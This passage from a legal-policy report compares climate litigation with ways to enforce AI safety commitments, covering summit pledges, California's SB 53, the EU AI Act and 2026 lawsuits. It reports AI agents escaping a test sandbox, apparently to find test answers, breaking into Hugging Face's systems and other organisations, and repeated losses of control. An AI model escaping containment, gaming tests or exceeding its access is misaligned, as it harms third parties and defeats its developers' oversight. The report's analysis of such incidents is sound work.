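A federal appeals court dismissed the case two to one in January 2020. The majority accepted that climate change was harming the claimants and that government policy had contributed. But to have standing in federal court, claimants must also show that a judge can probably remedy the harm. The majority doubted that a phase-out in one country would do so, and thought that supervising such a plan would involve judges in policy decisions for many years. The dissenting judge argued that even slowing the damage would be a worthwhile remedy. After several attempts to revive it, the case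 ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

European courts take almost the opposite approach. In Bonaire, the Hague judges summarised the Strasbourg case law as not requiring claimants to prove that correcting the government's failure would actually limit the harm. This difference matters in climate cases because almost no country can solve the problem alone, so a strict test of remedy excludes nearly all claimants.

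The *Juliana* majority still had reason to worry about supervision. An order to phase out fossil fuels gives a court no clear point at which to stop supervising, and the claimants had no agreed national figure comparable to Urgenda's 25 percent. They could not easily have taken one from the Paris Agreement. American courts enforce a treaty directly only if it was meant to have that effect or Congress has passed a law to carry it out, and Congress never passed such a law for Paris.

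Claimants can also lack standing because too many people share their problem. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a challenge to the Union's 2030 target by families from several countries. Its rules require private claimants to be affected in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else, and the families failed because climate change affects everyone. In 2024 the Strasbourg court had a similar concern about individual claimants, but addressed it by allowing associations to bring claims.

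### Do these rulings reduce emissions?

Researchers have counted climate lawsuits much more thoroughly than they have measured the results. *Let the courts decide?*, by Bookman, Doyle and colleagues, puts the number of climate cases at 3,096 by June 2025, almost two thirds of them in the United States. This total includes suits against companies, disputes over individual projects and suits that aim to weaken climate policy. Counting victories would also reveal little about emissions, since a government that loses can delay complying.

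The IPCC's 2022 assessment concluded, with medium confidence, that litigation had in some cases influenced the outcome and ambition of climate policy. The cases above support this. The German parliament strengthened its targets within months of Neubauer, and in the Dutch case the government closed a power station early. But there is no reliable estimate of how much either ruling reduced emissions.

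Such an estimate would have to account for selection, because campaigners tend to sue where judges are independent and environmental groups have money, and these countries might cut emissions faster anyway. Researchers could compare countries where claims succeeded with similar ones where a court narrowly refused a claim, but there are still very few big rulings, and the pandemic and the energy crisis came soon after several of them.

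Bookman and colleagues also warn that judgments can provoke a political backlash, and that people may lose faith in democracy if governments ignore court rulings. A narrower order may reduce both dangers. The Dutch government could check its compliance with Urgenda against a single number and a date, and the pandemic helped it meet the target on time. The French government, by contrast, spent two years arguing over whether its measures were sufficient to meet a target still seven years away.

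## International AI safety commitments and the domestic law that can reach them

Climate campaigners could cite figures that their governments had endorsed at UN conferences, but governments have endorsed hardly any comparable figures on AI safety. The most specific promises come from companies, so enforcing them usually requires a law that applies to companies.

### What governments have promised

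In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It warns that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and its signatories "resolve to work together" on the risks. The declaration is non-binding, and a judge would struggle to determine whether a government had failed to work together. It set up no review beyond further summits.

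At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration on international cooperation, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government also announced that 27 nations would develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Campaigners could have used an agreed threshold much as Urgenda used the IPCC's range. But later summits turned towards investment and adoption, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares AI rules.

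In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel summarises research each year but may not prescribe policy. The IPCC works under a similar restriction, so the panel's figures, like the IPCC's, could become useful in court if governments endorse them.

China has promoted a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists aims including developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", which is too general for a judge to apply. The article mentions no reporting or review of members' safety measures.

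The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026, but people at home have nothing to cite unless the two governments publish specific promises. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is fairly clear, but citizens of either country have almost no way to check whether their government is keeping it.

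| Instrument | Who made the promise | Binding? | Reporting or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | Further summits |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Companies that choose to follow it | No | Answers to an OECD questionnaire |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | No | Each company's own publications |
| Framework Convention on AI, 2024 | 20 countries and the EU have signed | Yes, once in force | Reports to a conference of members |
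| UN panel and dialogue, from 2025 | UN member states | No | Yearly scientific report |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 countries | Founds a body | None reported |

### What companies have promised

In the Hiroshima code, published in October 2023, the G7 governments ask companies that develop advanced AI to test their models, report on the models' limits and protect them from theft. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

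The companies' promises at Seoul were much more specific. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised that before the Paris summit of February 2025 it would publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on the risks at which it will restrict or stop work on its most capable models.

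In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If they cannot keep the risk below a threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". AGORA's database of AI laws and policies includes the full text.

The commitments are expressly voluntary, though they are firmly worded and state that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own remaining risk and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It can withhold commercially sensitive details, and no outside body reviews the results.

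Britain and South Korea announced the companies' promises but did not commit to enforcing them. People who press a company to keep its promise are not a compliance constituency in the strict sense, because no government made the promise. They can still use the same kinds of pressure, including suing if they can find a legal basis.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, is the main binding treaty in the field. It requires members to make AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

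The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU.

Three of its provisions could help domestic groups:

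- **Remedies.** Article 14 requires an "effective possibility for persons concerned to lodge a complaint to competent authorities" when AI violates human rights. People affected should also get enough information to contest a decision.
- **Oversight.** Article 26 requires each member to have an independent body with the powers and money to oversee compliance.
- **Reporting.** Article 24 requires a report within two years of joining and periodically after that.

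A court could apply some of the treaty's duties. A country with no complaints procedure at all plainly falls short of Article 14. But the article requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so it may add little for someone who already has a claim under another human rights treaty. Most of the other duties are to "adopt or maintain measures", and leave the government to choose which ones.

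The reports go to a conference of member governments, not to independent experts like those who review reports on torture. The conference may hold public hearings, but NGOs have no guaranteed right to submit shadow reports. A well-funded domestic oversight body might help NGOs more, as the Climate Change Committee has in Britain.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is weakest on the most dangerous models because it excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security activities, and generally doesn't cover research on systems that haven't been released. Members must address risks from private companies but can choose how. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, so a European campaigner would probably rely on the Act and cite the convention to help interpret it.

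### California's law on companies' own frameworks

California law provides the clearest basis for enforcing a company's promise. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that publishes a rule in its framework and then ignores it breaks the law by doing so.

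A court could apply these words fairly easily where the framework is precise. If it includes a promise that outside experts will test every new model before release, a judge can ask whether they did, but a judge can't check a statement like "We take biological risks seriously."

This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. SB 53 requires them to describe their thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum level of safety. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Similarly, Powell and Staton argue that effective courts make governments warier of ratifying treaties.

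The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers some promises that are not in the framework. For example, if a company falsely told reporters that an independent laboratory had tested its model for biological risks, the state could act.

SB 53 leaves several gaps:

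- It covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above that line and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.
- The duty to have a framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
- Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, also describes the attorney general's role.
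- Companies can redact trade secrets and security details. Their reports to the state on risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests.

Members of the public, including NGOs, can report a serious incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review companies' reports but is not required to review those from the public, so an NGO can't make officials respond.

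SB 53 does provide a route for international rules, because a company's framework must describe how it incorporates international standards. If governments agreed on a non-binding standard for testing whether a model can escape its developer's control, and a company wrote in its framework that it would follow the standard, California law would require it to do so.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

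The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a company has promised anything. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", test their models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. CSIS cites estimates that the Act's threshold would cover about eighteen models, compared with three under California's threshold.

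The Act doesn't say how much risk may remain after mitigation. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it agree to define the risks they will accept and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise, but a regulator can now examine whether companies keep it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

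According to CSIS, the code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

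Private groups have less power than the Commission to enforce the EU's AI Act. Firms that build products on a general-purpose model could be useful enforcers because they have a formal right to complain to the Commission about the model's developer. NGOs can send evidence but have no equivalent right. Approved consumer organisations can also enforce the Act through collective lawsuits, but they would have to show that a breach harmed or could harm consumers, which may be hard if the danger is a weapon that nobody has built yet.

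### Consumer law on misleading statements

Consumer law applies regardless of how much computing power a model took to train. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It has long treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as deceptive, and could apply the same reasoning to a safety policy. California's consumer law also lets private individuals sue over misleading business practices, but only if they lost money or property as a result.

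A customer who paid for a chatbot would have to show that the safety promise influenced the purchase. A hospital that chose a supplier because of its testing policy could claim this much more plausibly than someone who never read the policy. A company that sincerely made a promise and later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone, unless it kept advertising the old promise.

Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a voluntary code if the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The company must also have told customers that it was bound by the code, and the breach must be likely to affect their decision to buy. The Seoul promise not to deploy is firm, but outsiders would struggle to verify it because each company judges its own risks.

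### Could Congress cancel the state laws?

The US Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law with a federal statute. By autumn 2026 it had not done so for AI safety, and the laws in California and other states still stood.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws began in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that summer to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a second proposal failed to get into the annual defence bill, as Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reports. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the one President Trump signed that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some federal funding at risk.

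In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that pre-emption will need this kind of bipartisan compromise. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state leaders feared losing their power to regulate.

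For three years, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Its definition of development includes deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds, which is the decision the Seoul promise covers. SB 53 would therefore probably lose much of its force. Ordinary consumer law would still apply, because the draft exempts generally applicable laws.

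The draft would replace the state rules with federal ones, some copied almost word for word from SB 53. It would also let a federal agency license independent auditors and let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for companies' frameworks. Bullock considers it the best federal proposal so far but opposes it as written, because the pre-emption is so broad and a company might not have to act on an auditor's findings. Whether replacing the state rules would help enforcement depends largely on whether Congress requires companies to act on those findings.

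The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order set up a programme in which companies can give officials access to models before release. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for evaluating the models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

An unpublished framework is of little use to campaigners, because nobody outside the process can hold a company to rules they have never seen.

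### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. The accord is a domestic pledge that creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

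Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company promises:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
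4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

| | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None in the four layers |
| Withholding a dangerous model | Promised in extreme cases | Not promised |
| Outside evaluation | To be considered "as appropriate" | Promised |
| Board committee | Not specified | Promised |
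| Publishing a safety framework | Promised | Not in the four layers |

The accord would be easier to check in some ways, because a company either has an outside auditor and a board committee or it doesn't. But a company with both could release a model its auditor had called dangerous without clearly breaking the accord. The same release could break an explicit promise in the Seoul text.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a vague reference and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start". Until Congress acts, the bans on misleading statements offer the best legal grounds for enforcement. A company could face action under SB 53 or consumer law for falsely claiming to have appointed an auditor, but it would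 be much harder to take action against a company that openly admitted it had not appointed one.

### Tracing one promise

Suppose a company that signed the Seoul commitments publishes a framework saying it will not release a model that could help novices make biological weapons unless its safeguards block that help. Tests show that the safeguards fail, but the company releases the model anyway.

Nobody can sue under the Seoul text itself, and no US federal statute turns the promise into a duty. The government has other powers, which it can use whether or not a company has broken a promise. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it.

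In California, if the company and model are large enough, the release would violate SB 53 because the company failed to comply with its own framework. The attorney general could seek a penalty. The company's best defence would be that its framework left the final judgment to its executives, who honestly thought the risk was acceptable.

The company could also drop the promise before releasing the model. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so it might release the model before the public learned of the change. Leaving the old version on its website in the meantime could count as a misleading statement. But if the company announced the change, the state would probably have no case.

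In the EU, a company that deleted a promise from its safety framework would still have a duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Commission could order it to withdraw its model from the European market, whatever the framework said. But to show a breach, the Commission would have to establish that the company's safeguards were inadequate, which is harder than showing that it broke a written promise.

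The Seoul promise also covers development, where California law may be stronger than EU law. SB 53 requires a company's framework to address risks from models it uses internally, so a published promise to stop training a dangerous model would be enforceable in California. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though lawyers can dispute how far that exclusion goes when a company uses a powerful model internally.

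If the signatory is based elsewhere and offers the model in neither place, neither law is likely to help. Its own country may have a suitable statute, but the Seoul commitments do not require one.

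## Lawsuits over promises made by companies

Nobody can sue a company just for breaking the Seoul commitments, but a company's promise can still matter in a lawsuit under ordinary law. Some claimants argue that the company owed people a duty of care and that its promise helps to show what the duty required. Others argue that the promise misled the public. Climate campaigners have made both arguments against oil companies and an airline, and in 2026 American states and NGOs made similar arguments against AI companies.

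### Duty and deception

Suppose a chemical company announces that it inspects its storage tanks every month. In fact it inspects them once a year, and a tank leaks into a neighbour's well.

The neighbour can sue for negligence without having read the announcement, because a company that stores poison must take reasonable care. The announcement still helps the neighbour's case, since it suggests that the company thought monthly inspections were sensible and affordable. American courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care and not as the legal standard, partly to avoid penalising companies that set themselves high standards.

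A customer who chose the company for its safety record may have a deception claim even if no tank ever leaks.

| | Duty | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the promise | Evidence of what care requires | The wrong itself, if it misleads |
| Typical order | Change the conduct or pay for the harm | Change the statement, refund customers or pay a penalty |
| If the company drops the promise | The duty remains | Only past statements are open to challenge |

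### Shell and the missing number

In May 2021 The Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, had brought the case with other groups. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's oil and gas, which make up the great majority of the total.

The judges relied on the same general duty of care as the first Urgenda judgment. To decide what that duty required of Shell, they used climate science, human rights and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text about how companies should behave. Shell's website expressed support for the principles, but the judges thought they would apply whether or not Shell had endorsed them, so the decision relied far more on an international standard than on the company's own promise.

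The court of appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions and that this duty can go further than existing climate legislation. But it could not determine a percentage cut that applied to Shell, because the 45 percent figure was a global average and studies of the oil and gas sector reached different conclusions about what the sector should do. A single company's figure can also mislead, since selling gas to a power station that gives up coal raises Shell's emissions but may lower the world's.

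The judges also doubted that an order on customers' emissions would achieve anything. Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and a competitor would probably sell it instead.

A company that is keeping a reasonably ambitious promise can use it as a defence. Shell had set a target of halving the emissions from its own operations by 2030 from 2016 levels and had cut them by 31 percent by the end of 2023, so the judges saw no impending breach.

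Urgenda could cite a range of emissions cuts that governments had accepted for developed countries, but nobody had agreed on a range for oil companies. Claimants in AI cases would face the same difficulty if they asked a judge to decide how much risk a model may pose.

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025. That court reviews points of law, not facts, so the finding that experts disagree about the right percentage is hard to overturn. In May 2025 Milieudefensie announced a second case, to stop Shell developing new oil and gas fields. The new case doesn't depend on a percentage, and the court of appeal had already suggested that such investments might conflict with the climate goals.

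### A French law that requires a plan

A Paris court took a different approach in June 2026, in a case that Notre Affaire à Tous and others brought against TotalEnergies. A 2017 French law requires large companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" covering serious risks to human rights and the environment. TotalEnergies argued that the plan had to cover only risks within its control, and that the Paris Agreement binds states, not companies.

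The court rejected both arguments, according to Cornerstone Barristers. It relied heavily on the International Court of Justice's climate opinion to conclude that "environment" in the 2017 law includes the climate. It also held that the plan must cover emissions from customers burning TotalEnergies' fuel, because the company can influence them. This second holding drew on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and a 2024 British Supreme Court judgment about an oil well. The company has six months from formal notice of the judgment to add customers' emissions to its risk map and the related measures.

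This is a duty case, and the duty comes from a statute. The judges could tell the company to redo its plan without first choosing a percentage cut for the whole oil industry. Listing a risk demands much less of a company than cutting emissions by 45 percent.

### KLM, TotalEnergies and misleading advertising

The Dutch group Fossielvrij sued the airline KLM over an advertising campaign called "Fly Responsibly". In March 2024 an Amsterdam court found that 15 of the 19 statements it examined were misleading. Some were too vague, and others overstated what alternative fuels and tree planting could do about a flight's emissions.

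KLM had already stopped using the statements, and the court didn't order it to publish a correction. The airline may keep advertising flights, and even its environmental efforts, as long as it is honest and specific.

TotalEnergies lost a similar case in October 2025. Its French website had advertised an ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050 and described the company as a major player in the energy transition. Three environmental groups pointed out that it was also expanding oil and gas production. A Paris court agreed that these statements could mislead consumers and ordered the company to remove them, with a penalty for each day of delay. The court rejected the groups' claims about statements on natural gas and biofuels.

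These cases are easier to win than the Shell case because the judge only has to compare what a company says with what it does. They also change less, since TotalEnergies could comply by deleting some sentences from its website without pumping any less oil. A deception ruling might also lead other companies to say less about their climate plans, which would leave campaigners with fewer promises to cite.

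In the 1990s, campaigners accused Nike of tolerating abuse in its suppliers' factories, and the company publicly denied it. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, claiming that the denials were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which the state may regulate for accuracy. Nike settled for $1.5 million the following year, before any court decided whether the statements were true. Under this precedent, an AI company that describes its safety testing to potential customers may find it hard to argue that it was merely taking part in a public debate.

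### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The case centres on a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment supposed to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on those models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

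Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI's assurances are central to the deception claim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, the company missed or ignored signs of an escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

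These assurances are more useful to the state than a general statement that OpenAI cares about safety, because a judge can examine monitoring records and the design of a sandbox. OpenAI could answer that it described its normal practice honestly and that a failure doesn't make the description false. But under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to prove that the statements were likely to mislead the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

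The nuisance claim is closer to the duty theory. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares, and the state argues that insecure testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. This claim would survive even if OpenAI deleted every safety promise it had made. The promises could still help show that the company knew of the danger and what precautions to take.

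Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from houses, because the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids. Bonta has the advantage of suing in California, but a risk of future cyberattacks is less tangible than lead paint already in houses.

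The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants refunds, the surrender of profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who saw a misleading statement, the penalty would be $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual deceptive communications about medical implants.

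OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports that the company promised to keep working with the attorney general on standards for the whole industry. OpenAI says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to a statement reproduced in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

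The case also shows why it matters who brings a suit, since an NGO has no power to subpoena evidence before it files a case. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. The higher figure came out after California Attorney General Bonta's office began an investigation and served a subpoena. Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling even then, and of supplying little beyond public material and redacted messages.

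Bonta could in principle also enforce SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance".

### Florida and the 20 percent pledge

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. It separately accuses the company of negligence, alleging that OpenAI's duties of care "were assumed voluntarily" as a condition of selling ChatGPT in the state.

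The complaint cites two promises. One is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. Florida alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o model needed months of testing, but that the company evaluated it for only one week because it wanted to launch a day before Google released a competing product. The other is a pledge to give 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on how to control highly advanced AI. Florida alleges that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, mostly on old hardware, before the company dissolved it.

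The wording of the pledge matters. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date", spread over four years. If a company has 100 units when it makes such a promise and later has 1,000, it owes the team 20 units, or 2 percent of the new total. Florida's percentages could therefore be accurate without proving a breach. It is harder to reconcile the promise with the team's closure in 2024, less than a year into the four-year period.

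*Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, describes a Hawaii plaintiff's request for a court order pausing OpenAI's products in the state until the company adopts the safety measures it has itself called necessary, including the same 20 percent commitment. The suit applies the duty theory very directly. The judge would not have to invent a standard, but would still need a legal reason to hold OpenAI to its own.

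In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but the company was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack and public calls for a slowdown.

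### Four nonprofits against five companies

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

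They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack other computers or can escape their developers' control.

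Unlike California, which relies on OpenAI's reassurances, the nonprofits rely on the companies' warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. It also alleges that AI agents entered an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report.

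A warning is good evidence that a company foresaw a danger, but it isn't a promise. A judge can't use it to determine what a careful company would have done, except perhaps not build the product at all. The nonprofits accept this and ask for a halt. That makes their case much more ambitious than California's, and it could trouble a judge as *Juliana* troubled the American appeals court, because somebody would have to decide when development could safely resume.

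Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property to have standing under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations. It let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to dealing with the insurer's policy. The nonprofits might similarly point to staff time spent responding to the companies' conduct, but time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

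### Have international commitments played any part?

The opening paragraphs of both November complaints rely on state law and on the companies' own words and conduct, and mention no international commitment. Florida's complaint cites none in its 83 pages, although OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments. The Preparedness Framework is probably more useful to a claimant than the Seoul text, because OpenAI wrote it and it describes specific tests.

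Florida's complaint suggests how a claimant could use an international text. The complaint states that it brings no federal claim, but it cites federal rules on children's privacy as evidence of the public policy that should inform Florida's own law on unfair practices. A claimant could likewise cite Seoul as evidence of what the industry and many governments consider responsible. The Paris court did something similar with the OECD guidelines, though an American judge may be less receptive.

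### Subscribers who object to a slowdown

Opponents of restraint can also go to court. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

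The alleged agreement took shape largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

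The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. Since 2007 the US Supreme Court has required more than a claim that competitors acted alike, and four executives endorsing an idea in public may not count as an agreement. Even if there was one, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap engineering is dangerous, but the Court held that it couldn't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

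Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one. If the subscribers win, companies will have good reason to avoid joint safety commitments unless a government requires or authorises them. That would most restrict promises like those made at Seoul where they are most useful, because a company that fears falling behind may be willing to stop only if its rivals stop too.

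The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues for the case on safety grounds, saying that AI could escape human control if private deals between profit-seeking companies set the safety rules. But an order against the alleged agreement would remove one way of slowing AI development, whatever the plaintiffs' motives.

### The European investigations

European regulators are looking at the same kind of incident under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. An investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

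Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models during a test, so the companies can argue that the Act's exclusion for research and testing applies. The Commission could answer that a test which breaks into another organisation's computers is no longer confined to research, or that the companies' duties to manage risk cover how they develop models they later sell. If the companies are right, the Commission can't impose its large fines for this kind of accident, and California's nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on whether a model is on sale, may be more useful.

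## Who could enforce AI safety commitments at home

Most people who want AI companies and governments to keep their safety promises will never file a lawsuit, but they can still help enforce a promise if they benefit from compliance, can tell when the promise is broken, and have either leverage or a law they can invoke. The table compares nine groups on these conditions. Companies made most of the specific promises, so these groups would often be pressing a company rather than their own government.

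| Group | Gain from compliance | Can it see a breach? | Leverage | Legal hook | Documented action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | It is their purpose | Mostly from public documents | Publicity | Weak, because of standing | Four nonprofits sued five AI companies in 2026 |
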